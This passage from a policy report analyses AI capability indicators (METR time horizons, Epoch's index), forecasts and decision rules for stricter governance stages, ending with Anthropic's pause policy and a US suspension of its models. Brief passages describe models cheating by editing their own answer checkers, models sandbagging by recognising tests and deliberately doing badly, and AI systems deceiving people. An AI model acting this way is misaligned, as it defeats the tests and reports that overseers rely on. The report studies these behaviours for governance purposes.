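
Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80 per cent.

A two-hour horizon means that a model averages a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, and its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker less than an average success rate suggests.

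The human completion times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also mostly about software, with a clear goal and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different task lengths.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at no less than 16 hours for a 50 per cent success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 per cent. A gap of about fivefold is typical. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation, that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about one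 sixty-ninth. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A governance scheme concerned with dependable performance therefore has to rely on a figure that nobody has measured well.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves a different problem, which is that developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks. It treats every benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and every model as having a capability, C, on the same scale:

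expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from many test results. It can still compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results link their tests. When models saturate an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them, so the index keeps rising.

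Points on the index have no meaning outside it, so they are awkward to use as a trigger. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting them into time horizons. Among the models METR tested, a difference of about five points went with a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures imply about 2.8 doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 4.3 months.

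### The competing doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of 228 tasks. The estimated doubling time is 196 days over the full record since 2019, which uses older estimates for the earliest models. It is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK's AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that METR's 80 per cent time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. On AISI's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

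METR's latest results are from 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on tasks relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that progress is still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and should be checked against METR's own tables before anyone bases a trigger on them.

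| Reading | Models or measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 50 per cent horizon, since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | 50 per cent horizon, since 2023 | 131 days (95 per cent interval: 107 to 161) |
| METR, January 2026 | 50 per cent horizon, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| AISI, May 2026 | 80 per cent horizon | 4.2 months |
| METR's November update, as Faisal reports it | Longer tasks | about 3.6 months |

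A long data window includes years when progress was slower, while a short one contains so few models that a single unusual release can change the slope. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. About four months is a sensible central estimate of the doubling time for late 2026. Repeating the calculation with 89 and 196 days shows how much the estimated crossing date depends on that figure.

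In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined another source of error, which is that METR treats the human times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times are all wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon moves up or down by a factor of 2.3. That shifts a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at four months a doubling. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which brings the forecast date forward by about two months at most.

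This analysis could not test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the times METR recorded for those tasks would be too short. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also questions whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally difficult. In a re-analysis of METR's data, going from 3 to 30 minutes was easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and early 2025, frontier models moved through the easier range, so some of the rapid growth in the later data windows may come from the uneven scale.

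### The 16-hour ceiling and the scoring of cheats

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes to locate the 50 per cent point. Its January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at just five of them, so the other lengths were estimates. As models began to solve the hardest tasks, METR could no longer set a precise upper limit on their horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

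When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The model's 95 per cent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a rule had taken effect at 40 hours, METR could not have measured reliably whether the model had reached that threshold. METR's longer tasks raise the 16-hour limit, but they depend on estimates of how long people would need to complete them.

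Scores also depend on how METR handles cheating, such as when a model edits the program that checks its answer. METR uses software and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review them before it finalizes the scores.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 50 succeed honestly, 10 cheat and 40 fail. If METR counts the cheats as failures, the success rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is 16 hours. Leaving them out raises the rate to 56 per cent, and counting them as successes raises it to 60 per cent. Those rates give horizons of about 21 and 26 hours respectively, assuming the slope implied by Mythos Preview's two horizons and that cheating changes the odds equally at every task length. The difference between 16 and 26 hours equals nearly three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Counting cheats as failures suits a measure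 of useful work. But a model that cheats may still be able to do the task, and cheating can take skill that matters for security, so a regulator should ask for the result under each rule.

### From 16 hours to a working month

As an illustration, suppose a governance stage begins when a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. Nothing in particular becomes dangerous at 167 hours, and a model could do serious damage through tasks of a few hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses the same figure for a working month when it extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year.

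The number of doublings from a starting horizon of 16 hours is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

The time to reach the threshold is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time, counted from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 10 months, or January 2027. A doubling time of four months gives about 13.5 months, or spring 2027, and one of 196 days gives about 22 months, or January 2028.

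The starting value is itself uncertain, so the calculation should be repeated with both ends of METR's interval:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months | 6 months | 10 months |

If the stage requires an 80 per cent success rate, the starting point falls to 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching the trigger would then take 5.8 doublings, or about 24 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months, until around March 2028.

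The doubling time moves the date more than the other assumptions do. Raising it from 89 to 196 days adds 12 months to the central case. The range of starting values moves the date by about 11 months at a four-month doubling time, and the stricter success rate moves it by about 10. The errors can also add up, as the table's extremes of 5 and 28 months show.

The November results give a later starting point, GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. If a working week means 40 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, the model is 2.1 doublings short. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trigger would be met a little over seven months after the release, in April 2027. That agrees with the four-month estimate from Mythos Preview, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

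A model may occasionally complete a month-long task before its 50 per cent time horizon reaches a month. Extending Mythos Preview's fitted curve to 167 hours, about one working month, gives a success rate of about 12 per cent, though the curve is unreliable that far beyond the data. Officials should not treat the date when the 50 per cent horizon reaches a month as the first date on which a model could complete such a task.

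Published error bands can also be narrower than the real uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* gets its bands by resampling the models 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The bands therefore show how much the result depends on which models METR happened to test. They leave out uncertainty about the tasks, and they assume the trend continues.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

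The estimated crossing date may need its largest correction for differences between the tasks tested and the work the trigger is meant to describe. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived, and its sample of people so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence about automation. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work mainly in that they need no cooperation with others, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes.

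Naam compares the benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. By his calculation, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend.

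OpenAI's own figures look less flat. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

These accounts may both be right. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, and using a middle length for each, gives roughly these horizons:

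| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The models became much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80 per cent figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, so their growth rate is weak evidence. The October figure, however, matches Naam's.

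From these starting points, the 50 per cent horizon would reach 167 hours, or about a month of work, in about 32 months, in mid-2029. The 80 per cent horizon would take about 15 years to reach the same length, or a little over three years if it doubled every 4.2 months. If a legislature wrote "can do a month of AI research" into a law without specifying the success rate and the source of the tasks, estimates of when the threshold would be crossed could differ by more than a decade.

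METR's newer tasks point to the same weakness in the benchmark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to improve models at work that nobody can score quickly.

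How much this matters depends on the danger. Many network attacks resemble METR's tasks, since they involve software and have a clear result. The benchmark may therefore be a fair guide for a cyber trigger, but it probably gives dates that are too early for a trigger based on automated research.

### Limits on chips, power and money

A trend can also change. Developers have been using much more training compute every year, but this growth can continue only as long as they can get enough chips, electricity and money.

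Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what a slowdown would do. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and the algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. If both the horizon and compute have grown at steady rates, it follows that:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

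If compute grows half as fast, the horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate) takes twice as long to double. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, models would reach month-long tasks at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the older trend. At 80 per cent, the delay would be seven years, because more of the growth would have to happen after the slowdown.

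As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since algorithms barely differ within each family. Their model predicts that horizon plotted against compute forms a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. The data fit a line well, with an R² of 0.91, but the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They regard this as limited evidence.

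If the faster growth measured since then halved in January 2028, the 80 per cent horizon from the worked example would reach 167 hours only about two months later than it would without the slowdown. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, about 17 months later, so supply limits matter much more for distant triggers than for close ones.

*METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Developers have recently increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, and because it started from a small base, they can increase it much faster than they can buy chips. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5 per cent of a company's compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. It would take 31 per cent of the total after two years and 78 per cent after three, and from then on it could grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that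 horizon growth of tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. If the November figure is right, the slowdown has not begun, because a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

### Faster research in the other direction

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress, so their formula rules out a loop in which AI speeds up AI research enough to overcome a shortage of chips. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and events since publication have weakened it. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

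If the whole frontier sped up that much from the ECI rate of 14 points a year, the 80 per cent horizon would double every 2.3 months, and the 24-month forecast would shrink to about 13 months. That is a possible early case but a poor central estimate. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain to catching up with competitors, and cites economists who think higher spending explains a good part of it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from public models alone can be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

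METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no major ones in algorithms, compute or data, but was not confident in that conclusion, having changed its view several times during the work. Outsiders can't do much to check this conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

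Over the next year, faster research is a larger risk to an official's timetable than supply limits. Supply limits would at worst mean that the official prepared earlier than necessary, and in the projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, those limits do not take effect until about 2028.

### Forecasts of different events

Officials can consult published forecasts instead of extending a trend, but the forecasts are for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz warns that people who discuss "timelines" often have different milestones in mind.

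The AI Futures Project's forecasts include an AI system that can fully automate AI research. After METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the chance of such a system in 2027 is not far below 50 per cent, and criticises people who treat it as the expected case. Mother Jones reports that the more common view among people who fear such risks is that the timeline is a few years rather than a few months.

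The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. It asks about a much more demanding event, in which most panellists must agree that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so the experts' forecasts imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

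Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, hosts forecasts of when AI will pass certain sets of tests. A "weakly general" system must pass several, including a conversation test and a video game. The "first general AI system" must pass harder ones, including physically assembling a model car.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | 2027 |
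| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including physical work | October 2032 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

These definitions explain some of the 23-year spread. A system could automate AI research while robots still struggled with a model car, and a single difficult occupation can delay the FRI event. But the definitions don't explain all of it. If AI fully automated AI research in 2027 and progress then accelerated as AI Futures expects, the other events would probably follow within a few years. The FRI panel must therefore doubt that such automation is near, or that it would have such large effects.

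None of these events is a governance trigger, and an agency should not wait for them, because a model could cross a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons years before it met any of the four descriptions. The forecasts are more useful for judging whether the trend behind the agency's own indicator is likely to continue.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have erred in both directions, sometimes about the same trend. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a seven-month doubling time for AI's time horizon on tasks and found that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. So far, the seven-month doubling time looks too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the best model of September 2026 would have a horizon of 6.6 hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is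 about six times as long.

Others expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonable, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR later revised to about three and a half hours.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also projected faster progress than occurred. Commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared it with GPT-5's results. The scenario's fast curve reached an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. The scenario also had models scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75 per cent.

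Most of the scenario's error soon disappeared, though it had looked decisive at the time. In March 2026, METR measured Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at just over 3 hours, so the scenario's curve was only a few months early. Mowshowitz now puts the speed of AI research several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But Naam finds that, for real work, the scenario overestimated the length of tasks by a factor of more than 100.

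Greenblatt next erred in the opposite direction. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled, and attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. That implies AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times, although METR's range is wide.

FRI has also found forecasts that were too slow. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks may exaggerate practical ability, so this doesn't show that the 2050 date is wrong, but it is a reason not to plan around that date.

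An agency using these forecasts should record each one with its data window, success rate and task source, and recalculate whenever METR or a developer publishes new results. It should be slow to relax after a single disappointing model. An official who concluded from GPT-5 in August 2025 that a four-hour horizon was years away would nearly have been proved wrong by March 2026.

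## Deciding whether to move

Officials will almost never be certain that AI systems have crossed a threshold. They will have to estimate the probability from forecasts and unclear test results, and they could move to a stricter governance stage unnecessarily or too late. Comparing the harm from each mistake shows how likely a crossing must be before it is better to move.

### How high the probability must be

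Let p be the probability that AI systems will have crossed the threshold by the time the new duties take effect. C is the loss from moving needlessly, such as wasted tests and delayed products. L is the net loss from moving too late, which is the harm the duties would have prevented minus what they would have cost.

If officials move, they waste C with probability 1 − p. If they wait, they suffer L with probability p. Moving has the lower expected cost when:

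(1 − p) × C < p × L

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a year of unnecessary duties would cost $2 billion (C), and a year without necessary ones would cost $18 billion (L). The bar for moving is C ÷ (C + L), or 10 per cent. If officials put the probability that the duties are necessary at 15 per cent, moving has an expected cost of $1.7 billion and waiting has one of $2.7 billion. They should move, even though they think the duties are probably unnecessary.

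| Cost of moving too late | Move when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal to C | 50 per cent |
| 4 times C | 20 per cent |
| 9 times C | 10 per cent |
| 99 times C | 1 per cent |

Each duty has its own costs, so the same evidence can justify one duty but not another. An extra risk report that costs $20 million and could prevent $1.98 billion of harm has a bar of 1 per cent. If a halt to all frontier training costs $100 billion and could prevent $150 billion of harm, its bar is 40 per cent. At a probability of 15 per cent, officials should demand the report but not the halt.

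### Where the rule breaks down

People who agree on the probability that a stricter stage is needed can still disagree about how harmful it would be to move late or needlessly. Someone who thinks a late move would be 99 times as harmful as a needless one will move at a probability of 1 per cent, while someone who thinks the two are equally harmful will wait for 50 per cent. If test results leave the probability between those figures, they will still disagree about whether to move. How to weigh the two harms is a political choice, so the legislature should make it in advance and leave the agency to estimate the probability.

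When the possible loss is very large, even a tiny chance of it justifies moving. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance is enough, and almost any imaginable danger is at least that likely. Officials can't tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, so they should also require a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

The rule also depends on how long a stage lasts. The $2 billion in the example assumed that officials could lift the duties after a year. If the law were so hard to repeal that the duties lasted ten years, C would be $20 billion and the bar would rise from 10 to 53 per cent. The effects of moving late can be just as hard to undo, for example when a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights.

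Finally, officials can often wait for better evidence. Suppose the costs in the example build up evenly over the year, the probability is 15 per cent, and a reliable test would settle the question in three months:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait for the whole year | 0.15 × $18 billion = $2.7 billion |
| Move for the whole year | 0.85 × $2 billion = $1.7 billion |
| Wait three months, then follow the test | 0.15 × $4.5 billion ≈ $0.68 billion |
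| Move for three months, then follow the test | 0.85 × $0.5 billion ≈ $0.43 billion |

Waiting for the test is much better than committing to a full year of duties, but imposing the duties temporarily while the test runs is better still. Temporary duties work only if the test finishes on time and officials lift them when it finds no danger.

### The case for waiting

Developers and their customers start paying for new duties immediately, while the harm those duties are meant to prevent may never occur. The duties also delay benefits from AI, such as new medicines, and these delays can lead to deaths. Early rules may also address the wrong danger.

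New powers also outlast the officials who asked for them. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a later government could use a reporting system built for safety to watch companies, force them to work with intelligence services, or punish those out of favour. Mehta, who supports stronger oversight, also thinks strict rules could push some research underground.

If officials suspend a model and the danger turns out to be trivial, companies and courts will also be less willing to believe the next warning, which may be real.

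### The case for precaution

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if it will arrive before the harm does. If new models always come out before a trial of the old ones ends, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial, officials who insist on clear evidence about current models will never have it.

The harm may also be impossible to repair. Mehta points out that when banks fail, a central bank can flood the financial system with money. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control or an epidemic that has begun, so almost all the protection must be in place beforehand.

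People also get used to danger. A retroactive if-then commitment is meant to correct for this by having companies act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. A careful person in 2020 might have written that developers should pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. AI systems have since done this or come close to it. Under this commitment, developers would pause at least until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and the companies had put them in place. A borderline result would be enough, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

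But whoever writes the imaginary commitment has hindsight, and can pick a tripwire that AI has already crossed. Real commitments from that period have also needed correction. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 it changed this to a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and preparation, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for stricter safeguards.

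That could have been a sensible correction or the drift that retroactive commitments are meant to prevent. An authority can make the two easier to tell apart by publishing now what it would find alarming in two years, because it will then have to explain any change of mind.

The case for precaution is clearly stronger for duties that impose little burden and are easy to lift, such as reports and outside testing, than for an indefinite halt. The lost benefits and risk of abuse from a halt are large enough that officials should want much better evidence before imposing one.

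### Starting early enough

The probability in the rule refers to the day the duties begin to work, which can be long after the decision. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq. The lead time was therefore about 24 months, not counting the years of negotiation. The EU used part of that time to prepare a code of practice, which came out in July 2025.

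An indicator that doubles every d months grows over a lead time of T months by a factor of:

growth = 2^(T ÷ d)

In 24 months, an indicator with a four-month doubling time grows 64-fold. With a seven-month doubling time it grows about 11-fold. Dividing the trigger by this factor gives the reading at which preparation has to start. For the earlier example of a trigger, a 50 per cent time horizon of 167 hours, the readings are:

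| Lead time | Start preparing at, if the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025. A government that needed 24 months and expected the horizon to double every four months should therefore have started before GPT-5 came out. If it expected a doubling every seven months, it could have waited for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

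Officials who are unsure of the doubling time should plan for the faster one, because preparing is cheap. Suppose hiring testers and drafting procedures would cost $100 million if they turned out not to be needed, and being unprepared would cost $9.9 billion. Preparation is then worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds 1 per cent, even if imposing the duties is justified only at 10 per cent. A scheme should therefore have a low trigger for preparing and a higher one for imposing the duties.

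A legislature can also shorten the lead time by passing the stricter duties and accrediting testers in advance. Six months may then be enough, and officials can wait until the horizon reaches 59 hours before making the final preparations.

### Combining the indicators

The indicators become useful at different times, so a scheme can use each for a different purpose. It can use training compute to select which models to test, and the test results to decide whether the stricter duties apply. Incidents provide evidence only after something has gone wrong, but they can reveal dangers that the compute threshold and the tests both missed.

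To see how a test affects the decision, suppose officials start with a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. If the model reaches the pass level, the probability that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent

If the model falls short, the probability drops to about 2.4 per cent. If officials required a probability of at least 15 per cent, for example, they would impose the duties after the first result but not the second.

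Regulators could add a second test with the same error rates. If failing either test is enough to trigger the stricter stage, they will miss only 4 per cent of dangerous models but raise false alarms for 19 per cent of safe ones. If a model must fail both, false alarms fall to 1 per cent, but 36 per cent of dangerous models are missed. The either-test rule makes sense when the stage's duties cost little to comply with, but if they are expensive, it is better to require both.

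These figures assume that the two tests fail independently. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly could fool both, so the second test should work differently from the first. For example, it might examine the model's internal workings or measure how much the model helps real users.

The authority should count incidents regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, because incidents help show whether the compute threshold is in the right place. If a model causes an incident after scoring poorly on a test of the relevant ability, the authority should also reconsider other models that the same test cleared. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a detectable incident in any three months, three months without one would lower a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous to only about 8 per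 cent.

### A proposal borrowed from banking

Mehta's paper, presented in July 2026, proposes a more elaborate way to combine indicators. It draws on Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which let supervisors make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. This rule is macro-prudential, meaning it targets risks that build up across a whole industry. Mehta would apply the same idea to AI systems that developers use internally.

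The authority would watch a Capability Surge Index. Its main input is the recent growth of a quantity called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), added up across the most important developers. Crossings of dangerous-capability thresholds and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents would supplement it, because they react faster. For a single model:

ECAR = C × A × R

In this formula, C is effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. A is measured against the most autonomous systems so far, and R against the most widely used.

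Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent with a C of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, which give an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed too little, A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25, which would give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The authority uses the higher figure, so the agent falls in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose more.

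In the example, safety testing also counts for less when the testers lack independence or full access. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but only 588 count toward the required 1,000. The model also falls short on a measure of how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The developer has to isolate the agent more strictly, stop it from writing to production software, and arrange an independent evaluation before expanding the agent's use.

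When the index rises, the authority would have to respond in public, but it could decide for itself whether to tighten the rules. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". Requirements would tighten gradually with the trend, so that a company gains little by stopping just below a threshold or rushing to cross it. They could still tighten at once after a dangerous test result. They would also loosen in calmer periods, which Mehta thinks would help the scheme survive changes of government.

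The public response is the best part of the plan, since officials could not quietly ignore a warning. The index is flawed because it measures autonomy against the current leader. Suppose three developers have equally large, equally autonomous and equally widely used systems, each with an A of 1. One of them then doubles its system's autonomy without using more compute. Its A stays at 1, but the other two fall to 0.5, and the total ECAR drops by a third even though AI has become more dangerous. The authority would have to rely on the faster inputs to notice the increased danger.

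A fall in an index of speed is also a poor reason to loosen rules, because a model that can attack a power station stays dangerous when progress slows. A high reading would be more useful as a signal to start preparing. Nobody has tried the system in practice, and the paper contains no experiments. Mehta calls the thresholds illustrative and acknowledges the objection that such ratios could look rigorous when they are not.

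### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a trigger in advance. The company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a threshold.

The system worked while the safeguards were affordable. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which includes filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards anyway. The next levels would have been far more expensive. The company doubted that it could meet them alone, and it rewrote the policy before reaching them.

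GovAI notes that even the first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed this whenever a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the February version, Anthropic instead starts with lighter commitments and adds to them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

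The new policy still provides for a delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors already pose.

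Anthropic's reasoning makes sense under the decision rule. Suppose L is nine times C, but a pause by one company prevents only a tenth of the harm because its rivals carry on. The pause then prevents harm equal to 0.9 times C, so the bar rises from 10 to 53 per cent. A law that binds every developer keeps the bar at 10 per cent. GovAI similarly concludes that a company which sees the problem this way should push harder for regulation.

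GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to drop the commitment honestly than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. A legislature should worry more about how the commitment ended. The chief executive and the responsible official propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, so the company could remove a burdensome trigger before it took effect.

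### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, and without a stated trigger. It forced Anthropic's two most capable models offline ten days after the executive order that made the review of frontier models voluntary, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of Fable 5. Amodei refused a request to withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

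The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that the letter contained no details of the government's concern.

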